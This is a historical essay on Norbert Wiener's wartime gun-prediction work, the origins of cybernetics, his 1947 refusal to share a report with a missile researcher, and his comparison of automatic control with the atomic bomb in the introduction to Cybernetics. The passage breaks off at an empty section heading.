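# Norbert Wiener's "world of Belsen and Hiroshima": the 1948 comparison of cybernetics with the atomic bomb

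## Wiener's war work and the atomic bomb, 1940–1946

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Norbert Wiener wrote that the makers of the new science of automatic control could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician, a former child prodigy who took his Harvard doctorate at eighteen and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 until his death. People remember the sentence because the founder of the field was associating the field with a concentration camp and an atomic bomb, in the book that gave it its name. The new science grew out of a gunnery problem that he had worked on for much of the war.

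### Aiming ahead of an aircraft

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American war research. Bush judged one of Wiener's early proposals, a fast electronic computer using binary numbers, too far off to help in the war. In his autobiography, *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) recalls that he then considered working on ciphers, realized he knew too little about them, and settled on the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns.

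A gunner who aims straight at an aircraft will miss, because it will have moved by the time the shell arrives. Wiener compared this to a hunter aiming straight at a flying duck. A shell could take up to twenty seconds to reach its target, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison. In that time, a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covers well over a mile. So a person or mechanism has to predict the aircraft's position from its track so far, and the gun has to point there.

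Predicting an aircraft's position is mostly geometry if the pilot flies straight and level. Pilots under fire swerve, and Wiener granted that only a prophet who knew the aviator's mind could predict their path exactly. He relied on being able to partly predict the path from the aircraft's recent movements, because an aircraft cannot turn on the spot and a pilot's reflexes have limits.

### The predictor

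Wiener tried his first ideas on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer at MIT. The government then took up the project and assigned a young engineer, Julian Bigelow, to it. When Wiener and Bigelow fed their device, which they called the predictor, a path made of two straight lines meeting at an angle, the settings that followed smooth curves best made it oscillate violently at the corner. Repeated trials gave the same result. Wiener came to believe that the problem was inherent in prediction, and that a predictor finely tuned to smooth paths must overreact on rough ones. He compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. They could still build the best available compromise, but which compromise was best depended on the statistics of how often real aircraft flew smoothly and how often they swerved.

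Wiener's method treated successive readings of one coordinate of the aircraft, such as its height, as a statistical series, a run of numbers that varies irregularly but keeps the same general pattern over time. The method used records of such series to calculate how strongly a reading correlates with the reading one second later, two seconds later, and so on. The forecast was a weighted sum of past readings, with the weights chosen to make the average squared error as small as possible. Wiener admitted that he picked the squared error because it made the computation easier, not for its military meaning, and this choice later counted against him.

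A small case shows the rule at work. Suppose the series has mean 0 and variance 1, successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, and readings before the last one add nothing further. The forecast is then some multiple *a* of the last reading, and its average squared error is

1 − 2(0.9)*a* + *a*² = 1 − 1.8*a* + *a*²

The error is smallest at *a* = 0.9, where it equals 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Repeating the last reading unchanged (*a* = 1) gives 0.20, and ignoring it and guessing the mean gives 1. The best forecast is thus the last reading moved slightly toward the mean. The error grows quickly for forecasts further ahead. Two steps ahead, the correlation has fallen to 0.81 and the error has risen to 0.34. The error is 0.88 at ten steps and 0.985 at twenty, almost as large as the error from guessing the mean.

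Wiener's readings came as a continuous voltage, so the weighted sum becomes an integral. Write φ(τ) for the correlation between values τ seconds apart, *h* for how far ahead the forecast must reach, and *w*(*s*) for the weight on the reading *s* seconds old. The best weights satisfy

φ(*h* + τ) = ∫₀^∞ *w*(*s*) φ(τ − *s*) d*s*, for every τ ≥ 0

The equation requires that the remaining error have no correlation with any past reading. If a past reading were correlated with the error, it could still improve the forecast. (In the small case the same condition reduces to 0.9 = *a*.) Wiener could solve the equation because, luckily, he had already worked on a closely related one with the mathematician Eberhard Hopf. The solution was simple enough that Wiener and Julian Bigelow could build a circuit for it from resistors, condensers and coils.

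They next allowed for errors in the readings themselves, which extended the theory to a problem they had not set out to solve, the design of filters. A filter separates a message from unwanted disturbance. If a true signal of variance 1 arrives mixed with independent noise of variance 0.25, taking the reading at face value leaves an average squared error of 0.25, and multiplying the reading by 0.8 reduces the error to 0.20. Using a whole record of readings can reduce it much further. Radar engineers badly needed better filters. Telephone engineers had designed the older ones for the ear, which hardly notices shifts in the timing of a wave, but those shifts spoil the picture on a radar screen.

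### What became of the device

In July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow showed the predictor to members of the National Defense Research Committee, the government body funding it. The historian David Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, describes the demonstration using the committee's files. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories operated the machine and said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who supervised the work, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

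Wiener's prediction theory was of little use, at least for guns. It assumed a very long record of the past, while a gun crew could track a target for only a few seconds before it needed a prediction. Starting and stopping the apparatus over so short a run added false spikes to the data. The theory's use of squared error also suited gunnery badly, because a shell that bursts more than about ten metres from an aircraft does no damage, so a miss of fifty metres is no more useful than a miss of five hundred. Galison says that Wiener never got the forecasts to work more than a couple of seconds ahead. By November 1942 Bigelow himself had concluded that the method had no practical application to fire control at that time. On recorded flights it did only slightly better than a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. Wiener protested that two flights were too few for a fair comparison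 and asked for ten or a hundred, but the committee ended the project in January 1943. In his own, milder account, Wiener agreed that the performance he and Bigelow could compute did not look excellent.

Wiener's predictor was never used in combat. Gun crews instead used a Bell Laboratories director, the M-9, with a new radar and shells fitted with proximity fuzes, tiny radars that set off the charge near the target. The M-9 still assumed that the target held a constant height, which enemy bomber crews had quickly learned to exploit. In the summer of 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. These had no pilots, so they made none of the evasive maneuvers that Wiener had set out to predict. Automatic gunnery had its greatest success against them. By Mindell's figures, the guns brought down 1,286 V-1s between 17 July and 31 August, about a third of those launched in that period.

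Wiener's mathematics was used more widely than his machine. In February 1942 the committee circulated it in a restricted report, which engineers nicknamed the "yellow peril" for its yellow cover and its difficulty. The report became a book in 1949, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, credits both Wiener and the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov with discovering the theory. Designers of gun controls used the report during the war. After the war it was also useful to engineers working on controlled missiles, which are steered in flight and must estimate a target's position and direction from noisy signals. A request for the report from a missile researcher led to Wiener's public refusal of January 1947.

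### From the gun to cybernetics

Feedback means returning information about a system's results to its controls so that the system can correct itself. Wiener's example was a ship's gun turret. If a handle alone controls the motor, the turret will swing too little when the grease is cold and too far when it is warm. If the machinery instead measures the gap between where the gun points and where it should point, and drives the motor to close that gap, the state of the grease matters much less. Stronger correction helps up to a point, beyond which the turret overshoots, corrects too hard, and swings wildly back and forth.

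Wiener and Bigelow noticed that people aim in much the same way, by watching their error and acting to reduce it. This mattered because the system they wanted to describe included both the gunner and the enemy pilot. To get data, they had people chase a moving spot of light with a second spot, which they controlled with a crank rigged with weights and springs to feel completely wrong. The results were consistent enough for Wiener and Bigelow to tune the predictor to a particular operator at a particular stage of training.

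Wiener and Julian Bigelow reasoned that if a person performing a task is a feedback system, people should sometimes fail as feedback systems do. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients show no tremor at rest but swing more and more widely when they reach for a glass of water. Rosenblueth recognised this as intention tremor, which often comes from damage to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. In 1943 the three men published a paper that defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at reaching a goal, whether in an animal or a machine. In 1947 Wiener named the wider study of control and communication in machines and living things "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman.

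Galison puts the enemy pilot at the centre of this development. A gun crew could not see or question the pilot and could observe only how the aircraft moved, so Wiener treated pilot and aircraft as a single unit and modelled only its motion. The forecast was the same whether a wobble came from a gust, a design fault or a nervous pilot. Wiener then extended this treatment to the gunner on his own side, and later to anyone who acts with a purpose. By late 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had given Wiener a list of fourteen mental properties to reproduce with circuits. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the 1943 definition of purpose excluded nothing, since a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would qualify. Wiener and Rosenblueth replied by distinguishing passive objects from active ones such as guided missiles, which correct their own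 course, though they were willing to call even a loaded roulette wheel purposeful.

Mindell doubts that Wiener originated the idea of treating the human operator as part of a feedback system. In May 1941 the MIT engineer Harold Hazen had already urged the committee to study the operator as a servo, or self-correcting mechanism. A year later E. B. Ferrell at Bell Laboratories analysed eye, brain, muscle and handwheel as one feedback loop. Wiener hardly ever cited this engineering tradition. The evidence for Mindell's view is strong, but Galison's story still holds as an account of how Wiener himself reached the idea. The idea may have become attached to Wiener's name because Hazen and Ferrell were working under wartime secrecy, while Wiener, whose contract had ended by early 1943, could publish as he liked and took the idea to physiologists.

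### Belsen, Hiroshima and Wiener's reaction

Bergen-Belsen was a Nazi concentration camp in northern Germany. Tens of thousands of prisoners died there, mostly of starvation and disease, and the British troops who entered it in April 1945 found thousands of unburied bodies. On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, killing some 100,000 people, according to the National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*; other estimates are higher. A second bomb struck Nagasaki three days later.

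Wiener had come close to working on the bomb. During the war Bush sent him to the chemist Harold Urey, who wanted help with separating uranium isotopes. Wiener was busy with the predictor, showed little enthusiasm, and heard no more about it. Younger associates who did join the project talked to him with what he calls "disconcerting freedom", so he knew roughly what was coming. He was not a pacifist in those years. Mindell found that he had proposed anti-aircraft shells filled with flammable gas, and ways to set fire to forests and grain crops.

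In his autobiography, Wiener describes himself as startled by the news of Hiroshima but not surprised. He had hoped that something in the bomb would fail at the last minute. He was glad that the war had ended without an invasion of Japan, but he was deeply uneasy. He thought that earlier wars, however savage, had stayed more or less local and had needed the sustained will of millions, whereas now a few thousand people could threaten millions with destruction at little immediate risk to themselves. He also did not believe that secrecy would protect the United States for long, because using the bomb had shown every rival that one could be built and that they had better have one.

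Wiener harshly criticized how the decision was made. He thought the project's administrators had a personal interest in seeing the bomb used, because they had spent billions of dollars and would have to justify the spending to Congress. He wondered whether the country would have dropped it on a white enemy. He complained that officials had flatly rejected the idea of showing the bomb to Japanese observers first. New Frame recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard had campaigned for this early in 1945. Wiener also sensed in some of his colleagues a gadget-lover's wish "to see the wheels go round".

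Wiener says that all this passed through his mind on the day of Hiroshima. That is hard to accept as it stands, because he was writing about a decade later, after the atomic spy trials and loyalty investigations that he claims to have foreseen. He also gets the order of events wrong, describing his 1947 refusal before the events of August 1945. His memoir is therefore better evidence of what troubled him than of when it began to trouble him.

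Others describe a more violent reaction. In a review of Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's biography *Dark Hero of the Information Age* in *The New York Review of Books*, the physicist Freeman Dyson writes that Wiener was outraged, saw the bombings as a crime against humanity, blamed the scientists who had built the bomb, and resolved to have nothing more to do with government or industry. In his memoir, Wiener is easier on the scientists, saying that policy-makers ignored their qualms, and Mindell notes that he continued to consult occasionally for the military into the early 1950s. Dyson also criticizes an earlier biographer, Steve Heims, for casting Wiener as the good genius of science and the mathematician John von Neumann, who kept accepting government money, as the evil one. Heims replied in a letter to the *Review* that his 1980 book has many passages on the two men's friendship.

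The bomb also made Wiener reconsider his own work. Since 1944 he had been thinking about the automatic factory, in which a computing machine would read the instruments and drive the machinery without human operators, and he feared that it could cause the worst unemployment yet seen. He thought the new ideas were less revolutionary as science than the bomb, but that their social possibilities were enormous "for good and for evil". For a time he considered suppressing them, as the government kept its own secrets. He decided against it because the ideas "belonged to the times" and other people would soon arrive at them and might say less about the dangers, an argument he repeated in the introduction to *Cybernetics*. He chose publicity instead and went first to the trade unions, where two officials wished him well but would not pass his warning on to their members.

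## The refusal to help with missiles, 1946–1948

A one-page letter about missiles brought Wiener national attention, although he could not get the unions to pass on his warning about automatic factories. In *The New York Review of Books*, Freeman Dyson writes that the letter made Wiener as famous at fifty-two as he had been as a child prodigy.

Wiener had already written a letter of resignation to the president of MIT in the fall of 1945, according to the historian Ronald Kline's encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert*. He meant to leave science altogether because he thought scientists now supplied the military with its weapons and no longer controlled their own work. He may never have sent the letter, and he stayed at MIT.

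### The request and the reply

After Hiroshima, probably in 1946, a research scientist working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company requested a copy of the wartime report because it was out of print and he could not find one. The *Atlantic Monthly* described his employer only as "a great aircraft corporation". Triclot identifies it as Boeing in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (2006).

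Wiener recalls that he showed "the letter" to a colleague with a flair for journalism, who told him to send his answer to the *Atlantic* as the basis for a longer article. The magazine printed the answer itself in January 1947. Wiener later reflected that he had bound himself to a deep moral commitment while his colleague had risked nothing. He says he might have hesitated if he had thought it through, though he would probably have put the hesitation down to cowardice.

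Readers were ready for Wiener's refusal. The cultural-studies scholar Xuenan Cao (2025) points out in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* that only five months earlier *The New Yorker* had published John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which follows six residents of the city through the bombing.

The printed letter concerns one finished wartime paper and contains nothing about factories, computing machines or a general science of control. It does not support the account in Wiener's memoir, where he says that the man had asked about his newer work and connects the refusal with his worries about the automatic factory. In the letter, Wiener connects his work with the atomic bomb only through the missile, which he calls "the still imperfect supplement to the atom bomb and to bacterial warfare". He made the broader comparison, between the bomb and a whole new science, later in the year.

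### The argument of the letter

In *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Wiener first points out that the researcher is free to request the report from the government organization it belongs to. He spends the rest of the letter explaining why he will not supply it himself.

Scholars customarily gave scientific information to anyone who seriously wanted it. Wiener argues that after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody can follow this custom without thinking, because giving information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He says the exchange of ideas needs some limits when a scientist's work can determine who lives and who dies.

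Wiener thought the military had set the wrong limits on scientific exchange. During the war, its agencies had restricted contact between scientists on related projects, and even between scientists on the same project. He wrote that if this continued in peacetime, it would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" and eventually to the death of science. He does not explain why, but presumably scientists who see only one piece of a project cannot judge what the whole is for, and so cannot take responsibility for it.

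Wiener was now objecting to secrecy while practising it. He admitted that he was acting as the censor of his own ideas, but said he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". His complaint was therefore about who decides what to withhold. This position is consistent, but it puts a lot of trust in scientists. If every researcher withheld whatever he personally judged dangerous, science might suffer about as much as it would under a military censor.

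Wiener then cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. Its makers, he says, had found that a scientist in this kind of work ends up giving unlimited power to the people he least trusts with it. He adds that in the present state of civilization, spreading information about a weapon makes it practically certain that someone will use it. This claim is too strong, and Wiener later gave a counterexample in his memoir. He wrote that the Germans certainly knew how to make poison gas, but that international morality and policy had held them back from using it against cities.

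The missile's only practical use, Wiener writes, is "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and it gives American civilians no protection. He can imagine it only as a way of extending kamikaze fighting, the suicide attacks of Japanese pilots, to whole nations. He adds that owning such weapons would endanger the United States by encouraging "the tragic insolence of the military mind".

The flying bombs that Germany had launched at London fit this description well. But engineers can also steer a missile at an attacking bomber, and such a missile protects the people underneath. Wiener knew this problem well, since he had worked during the war on hitting bombers with shells. The letter's argument is weakest here. If some missiles defend cities, the case for refusing to help depends on which kind the researcher was building, and Wiener gives no sign of having asked.

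Wiener concludes that since he does not want to take part in "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples", he must take responsibility for whom he tells about his ideas. He concedes that the researcher can get the report anyway with enough effort, so Wiener can protest only "pro forma". He is still glad that copies are scarce, because this has given him a chance to raise the moral issue. He says he is drawing the letter to other scientists' attention so that they can make their own decisions if they face a similar request.

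Wiener also wrote in the letter, "I do not expect to publish any future work of mine" that could do damage if "irresponsible militarists" got hold of it. He was stating an expectation, and it covered only future publications. He said nothing about giving up research or keeping his past work out of print. People have often overstated this. Triclot has him swearing not to publish such work, and Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, calls the letter a refusal to cooperate with the government, although Wiener had told the researcher to apply to the government.

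### The withdrawal from Harvard

Around the same time, Wiener had agreed to speak at two meetings. One was a conference on applied mathematics for Princeton's two-hundredth anniversary, where he lectured on prediction theory. Wiener says he knew the material could eventually have military uses, but counted on his abstract presentation and "the natural inertia of many of my colleagues" to prevent any quick application. It was odd for him to rely on this while refusing to send a missile engineer his paper on the same theory.

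Wiener was then offered a job on a computing project at the University of California. A former MIT colleague who had moved back there had been recommending him, without asking him, as its head or consultant. The Bureau of Standards was to run the project, but Wiener was sure that the armed services would take up all its capacity for years. The post would also have meant secrecy, a police examination of his opinions, and administrative duties, and he thought the combination would have broken him in a few months. He declined with the *Atlantic* letter in mind, but admits that he would probably have done so anyway, since he did not fancy himself as an administrator.

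Having turned down one military connection, Wiener felt he could not keep another. He had promised a paper to a symposium on computing machines that Howard Aiken was organizing at Harvard. Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance sponsored the meeting, which ran from 7 to 10 January 1947, according to a notice titled *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947). The meeting drew 336 representatives of universities, industry and government laboratories, who saw a demonstration of Harvard's Mark I calculator and a preview of the unfinished Mark II.

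About two weeks before the meeting, Wiener went to Aiken, explained the California offer, and asked to be released from his promise. He understood that there was time to take his name off the list of speakers. Aiken instead crossed it out on the printed programs, which then went to the participants and the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether the crossed-out name was connected to his letter, and he said it was. When the reporters then went to Aiken, he assumed that Wiener had plotted to discredit him and turn the meeting into a scandal. Kline confirms that the press reported both refusals in 1947, but the account of the quarrel comes only from Wiener.

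The withdrawal rested on a broader principle than the letter did. In the letter Wiener refused information to someone who had told him which weapon it was for, whereas at Harvard he objected to the sponsor, regardless of his paper's subject. Following this principle strictly would have cut him off from much of American science, because the armed services funded so much of it. He followed it in part; Triclot says that he left computer science, where most of the money came from military agencies, and turned to projects such as artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. But Mindell found that he still consulted occasionally for the military into the early 1950s.

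### Objections to the refusal

The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists, but James Fenwick, a writer for the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, thought it was very unusual. In the two-part article *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) praised Wiener as honest and courageous at a time when the military had almost completely taken over free research. He thought most scientists were content to enjoy their new prestige and higher salaries. He then argued that Wiener's position was inconsistent, and said that others with lower moral standards but more consistent logic had already attacked it successfully.

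Fenwick asked whether withholding some results would mean withholding all of them, since no one can tell which will turn out to have a military use. This is not a very strong objection to the refusal itself, because the researcher had said what he wanted the paper for and Wiener did not have to predict anything. It is a much stronger objection to the promise about future publications. An author cannot ask every reader what he is working on, and almost any result in Wiener's field "may" do damage in the wrong hands. His theory of filters was useful to telephone, radar and missile engineers. Taken literally, the promise would have stopped him publishing *Cybernetics*, which came out the following year.

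Fenwick also asked how anyone could oppose killing civilians with missiles but condone the same slaughter by area bombing. In the letter, Wiener had refused to join in bombing defenceless people by any method. His war record is harder to defend, since it included proposals for setting fire to forests and grain crops. In his memoir he concedes part of Fenwick's point, saying he sees very little difference between an atomic bomb and an ordinary bombardment in the number of people killed and wounded. He worried instead that so few people could now wage such a war, and so cheaply for each person killed. One could say the same of missiles, which also put no aircrew at risk.

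This is a good reason to think that the new weapons make war more likely, but it doesn't excuse the old ones. Wiener also had no answer to Fenwick's related question of why it should be moral to kill a civilian in uniform but immoral to kill one out of uniform. The usual answer is that the soldier, conscript or not, is taking part in the attack. But Fenwick thought that modern states mobilized everyone and everything for war, and on that view a munitions worker is taking part too.

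Fenwick next charged that Wiener blamed the military for something scientists had started. He pointed out that scientists, including the former pacifist Albert Einstein, had told the army and navy what nuclear fission could do and had pushed the research through despite bureaucratic short-sightedness. The facts are right, but they fit the letter quite well, since Wiener complains there that scientists themselves hand over the power and regret it later. He also partly defended them in the memoir. He wrote that men such as Einstein, Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr had come together because of the threat from Nazi Germany, but that the bomb was ready only after Germany's defeat, when their reason for building it had gone.

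Above all, Fenwick doubted that one person's refusal could matter. He argued that research had become collective and that only big business and the government could pay for it. During the war, Harvard, MIT and Columbia alone had received more than $200 million in research contracts. He concluded that Wiener had made a "brave but utopian gesture", and that only socialism could remove the causes of war. Triclot finds a similar tension in Wiener's thinking, because Wiener knew that inventions no longer came from isolated inventors but still held the individual inventor responsible for them.

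By calling his protest pro forma, Wiener had already conceded that it would not keep the theory from Boeing. He could still make other scientists think before they answered the next request, and his letter helped do that by reaching the newspapers and provoking a two-part reply in the socialist press. He also recognized the pressure on those scientists. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* quotes a remark from *Cybernetics* that a blend of "wheedling, bribery, and intimidation" will bring a young scientist to work on guided missiles or the atomic bomb. The same article argues that many leading intellectuals were appalled by the bombings, but that Wiener was unusual among technologists in drawing a general theory of personal responsibility from them.

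Other scientists put more of their effort into changing government policy. In November 1947 Einstein published "Atomic War or Peace", also in the *Atlantic*. Cao recounts that Einstein criticized the United States, then the only country with the bomb, for refusing to outlaw it unless other countries accepted American terms for international control. Wiener also tried to change policy, writing articles against the arms race. Triclot notes that these were not very original and largely matched the position of the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had founded.

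Wiener kept returning to the letter's theme. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted the letter in February 1947, and that August it published an article by him whose title described the armed services as unfit to be "almoners", or distributors of charity, for education and science. In 1948 he published "A Rebellious Scientist after Two Years".

### The wartime report in print

By 1949, the paper that Wiener had refused to send was on sale as a book that any missile engineer could buy. A bibliography in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) identifies the original as Report 370 of 1 February 1942 and lists the book's publishers as the Technology Press in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Wiley in New York.

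Strictly speaking, Wiener had not broken his word, because his promise concerned future work and this was past work that belonged to the government. The book is harder to reconcile with the rest of the letter. In 1947 he had been glad that the material was hard to find, and had said that he must take responsibility for whom he told about his ideas, but publishing the book made them available to everyone. He could have answered that open publication was at least better than a secret literature that only the military and its contractors could read, which was what he had most condemned.

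Wiener might also have pointed out that the theory was not his alone. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had published his version in French in 1939, and Wiener, by his own account, learned of it only at the end of 1941, when his report was nearly finished. But Wiener's version was more useful to someone building a missile, who needs to know how to calculate the prediction. As Cao reports, Wiener noted that Kolmogorov had found only how small the average squared error could be, whereas he himself had found the operation that achieves it. In the earlier example, where successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, Kolmogorov's kind of answer is the error, 0.19, and Wiener's is the instruction to multiply the last reading by 0.9.

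Cao makes a more serious accusation, that the 1949 book drew attention away from the crime of the atomic bomb and gave the American state a chance to repair its reputation by displaying the civilian uses of wartime science. Cao claims that Wiener, under moral pressure after Hiroshima, went along with this by recasting a theory of weapons as a theory of communication.

The evidence for this is poor. Cao cites no official who intended the book to have such an effect, and concedes that it was a highly technical work hardly meant for non-specialists, so it was unlikely to sway the public. Cao's quotations also show that Wiener was already treating messages and flight paths as the same kind of statistical series in the 1942 text, three years before Hiroshima, so he cannot have invented the connection with communication to cover up the bomb. Cao describes the wartime work as missile guidance, but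 Wiener had been predicting the paths of aircraft for gunners. Cao also suggests that Wiener refused the researcher because the war was already won, but the remark about victory comes from the *Atlantic*'s editor, and Wiener's own reasons did not depend on victory.

Cao has a better point about how later editions presented the theory. The preface to the 1964 reprint describes the work as a contribution to the design of communication systems and does not mention its part in weapons research.

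## What the introduction to Cybernetics argues, 1947–1949

In his *Atlantic* letter Wiener had withheld one paper from a man building one kind of weapon, but by the end of 1947 he was about to publish a whole science and had to decide what to tell the public about it. He finished the introduction to *Cybernetics* in November at the National Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City, where he was working with Arturo Rosenblueth. He had agreed to write the book that spring, during a visit to France, after his MIT colleague Giorgio de Santillana introduced him to a Paris publisher.

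Wiener had already told de Santillana of his doubts about publishing. In a letter of October 1945, which the historian David Noble quotes in *Forces of Production*, he said he knew "no way to publish without letting my inventions go to the wrong hands". (Noble adds that Wiener never sent his letter of resignation from MIT.) In the last pages of the introduction, Wiener explains why he published after all. He corrected misprints and "a few errors of content" for the second edition of 1961, but kept the date and the words "I write in 1947", so he seems not to have updated the argument.

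### The automatic factory

Just before the passage, Wiener describes a better artificial leg. An ordinary one restores support but not sensation, so the wearer cannot feel where the knee and foot are and walks unsteadily on rough ground. He proposes putting strain or pressure gauges in the joints and sole and passing their readings to healthy skin, perhaps through vibrators.

He then describes a factory controlled by much the same parts. A fast computing machine can take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers instead of numbers, and instead of printing numbers it can drive motors and solenoids, which are coils that move a metal rod when current flows. Gauges on the motors supply the feedback. Wiener calls the computer an "ideal central nervous system" for automatic control. He thought the United States needed only an engineering effort on the scale of wartime radar to build an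 assembly line without workers.

Other people were also thinking about automatic factories. In November 1946, as Noble recounts, *Fortune* magazine published "Machines Without Men" by two young Canadians, J. J. Brown and E. W. Leaver, who had worked on radar during the war. The factory they described had sensors, a computer, motors that corrected their own errors, and "hand-arm machines", or industrial robots. Ford set up an Automation Department in 1947. By October 1948 the department had approved some 500 devices at a cost of $3 million, and expected them to raise production by 20 percent and eliminate a thousand jobs. These devices mostly moved parts between machines and used almost no feedback. Wiener and the Canadians, by contrast, wanted a general-purpose system that could switch to a new product when someone changed its instructions.

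### Nothing to sell

Wiener compares the new machines to slaves. The machines spare everyone the cruelty of slavery, but people who compete with slave labour have to accept its conditions. He says he does not know whether it would be good for humanity to be rid of menial work. He is sure only that it would be wrong to judge the machines by the money they save, which is how he expects American business to judge them.

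Wiener gives the example of the steam shovel, arguing that no labourer with a pick can live on a wage low enough to compete with it. Suppose a shovel moves earth at a cost of ten cents a cubic yard. A man who moves ten yards a day can then earn at most a dollar. If he needs five dollars a day to live, he cannot save his job by accepting lower pay. Wiener thought this "first industrial revolution" had devalued the human arm, and that a second one would devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

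The steam shovel does not quite prove this, because a machine can ruin one trade without leaving its workers unemployable. Labourers who lost digging jobs could still be paid for other work, including routine judgement, and cheaper digging left their customers with money to spend on other work. Wiener's conclusion follows only if the second revolution also eliminates the jobs that displaced workers would move into, and he assumes this when he asks the reader to take that revolution "as accomplished".

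Brown and Leaver thought industry would have to prevent mass unemployment in its own interest, because automatic factories need a mass market and people without wages cannot buy the goods. They recommended retraining, higher pay and a working week of two or three days. But a single company has little reason to follow these recommendations, because if it replaces its workers, it saves all their wages and loses only the little they spent on its products. Wiener did not expect the market to solve the problem. He wanted a society based on "human values other than buying or selling", and thought getting there would take planning and struggle.

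Oil refineries are an early test, since liquids flow through pipes and instruments can easily monitor them. Texaco put its Port Arthur refinery under digital computer control in 1959. Noble reports that American refineries employed 113,800 production workers in 1947, 112,500 in 1957 and 81,900 in 1964, while output per worker rose steeply. Technical and supervisory staff grew as a share of the workforce, much as Wiener had guessed. At Humble Oil's large Baytown refinery, 38 percent of the displaced workers became long-term unemployed. These losses were serious, and computers were only one cause. But in 1964, seventeen years after Wiener wrote, the industry best suited to automatic control still employed nearly three-quarters as many production workers as in 1947.

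### The unions and Walter Reuther

By November 1947 Wiener had taken his warning to one or two senior figures in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a large federation of American unions, and had received only a sympathetic hearing. He blamed the way union officials were trained. They went straight from being workmen to being administrators, and knew a lot about wages and shop disputes, but were not ready for questions about whether there would be any work at all.

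In the spring of 1949 General Electric twice asked Wiener to speak to its control engineers, and once it also asked for his advice on self-correcting mechanisms. He refused both times. Noble places Wiener's failed approaches to a union researcher and an official of the typographers' union after these refusals. But Wiener was already describing such failures in 1947, so at least some of the approaches must have come earlier.

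On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. Noble (1995) reprints the letter in *Progress without People*. Wiener told Reuther what he would have advised the company to do: build a small, cheap, fast computing machine, connect instruments to its input and moving shafts to its output, and have artificial sense organs check the shafts. Engineers could adapt the machine to each industry by "taping" it, which would now be called programming. He expected this to lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, but that large-scale unemployment might come within two years if a war took workers into the services and industry rushed to replace them.

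Wiener offered Reuther two choices. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for an organization that served labour, or it could favour "complete suppression" of the ideas. He promised to support either policy without payment, but warned that others would come upon the same ideas whatever he did. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for a company with a decent labour policy, though he knew of no group that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

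Reuther telegraphed four days later that he was deeply interested and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit once the union had finished negotiating with Ford. The two men corresponded for several years. According to Triclot, they considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but never did.

### What Wiener compares with the bomb

After his account of the unions, Wiener says that the people who helped start cybernetics are in a moral position that is, "to say the least, not very comfortable". They have helped create a science with great possibilities for good and evil, and can only hand it over to the world as it is, "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". The two names describe the world that will receive the science, and he does not liken a computing machine to a concentration camp or a bomb.

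The comparison with the bomb comes two pages earlier, where Wiener writes that "long before Nagasaki" he had seen in automatic control "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". With the word "another", he is comparing automatic control to atomic energy, since both could have very large effects on society, good or bad. ("Long before" overstates the interval, since by his own account he had been thinking about the automatic factory since 1944.) One could also compare the people who developed the two technologies, but that comparison depends on the *Atlantic* letter, where he had said that the bomb's scientists gave unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. The introduction does not mention those scientists.

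Wiener's comparison is quite limited as a nuclear analogy, a way of reasoning about machines by comparing them with atomic energy, atomic weapons or the scientists who made them. He does not compare the physics or the destructive power, and he predicts no sudden catastrophe. He measures the engineering effort against radar, not the bomb project. The harms he describes in detail are lost wages and jobs, though he also fears the concentration of power. He comes closest to a story of machines taking over when he says that the dominance of machines imagined by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler has become a real problem, but he immediately explains this in terms of competition with mechanical slaves. He warned about machines that pursue the wrong purpose only later.

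Automatic control would also be harder for a government to restrict than the bomb. The wartime bomb project needed vast plants for separating uranium, while Brown and Leaver counted more than ten thousand American manufacturers of the kinds of devices that an automatic factory needs. A government can guard a few uranium plants far more easily than it can ration photoelectric cells and motors, so Wiener's comparison does not imply that controls designed for atomic energy would work for computing machines.

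Wiener does not explain why he put a Nazi camp next to an American bombing. Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books that Wiener saw the atomic bombings as a crime against humanity. That is consistent with the pairing, but Dyson was describing Wiener's reaction to the news in 1945, not this sentence. The wording shows only that Wiener counted an act of his own country, as well as one of its defeated enemy, among the things that characterized the world of 1947.

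### The case against suppression

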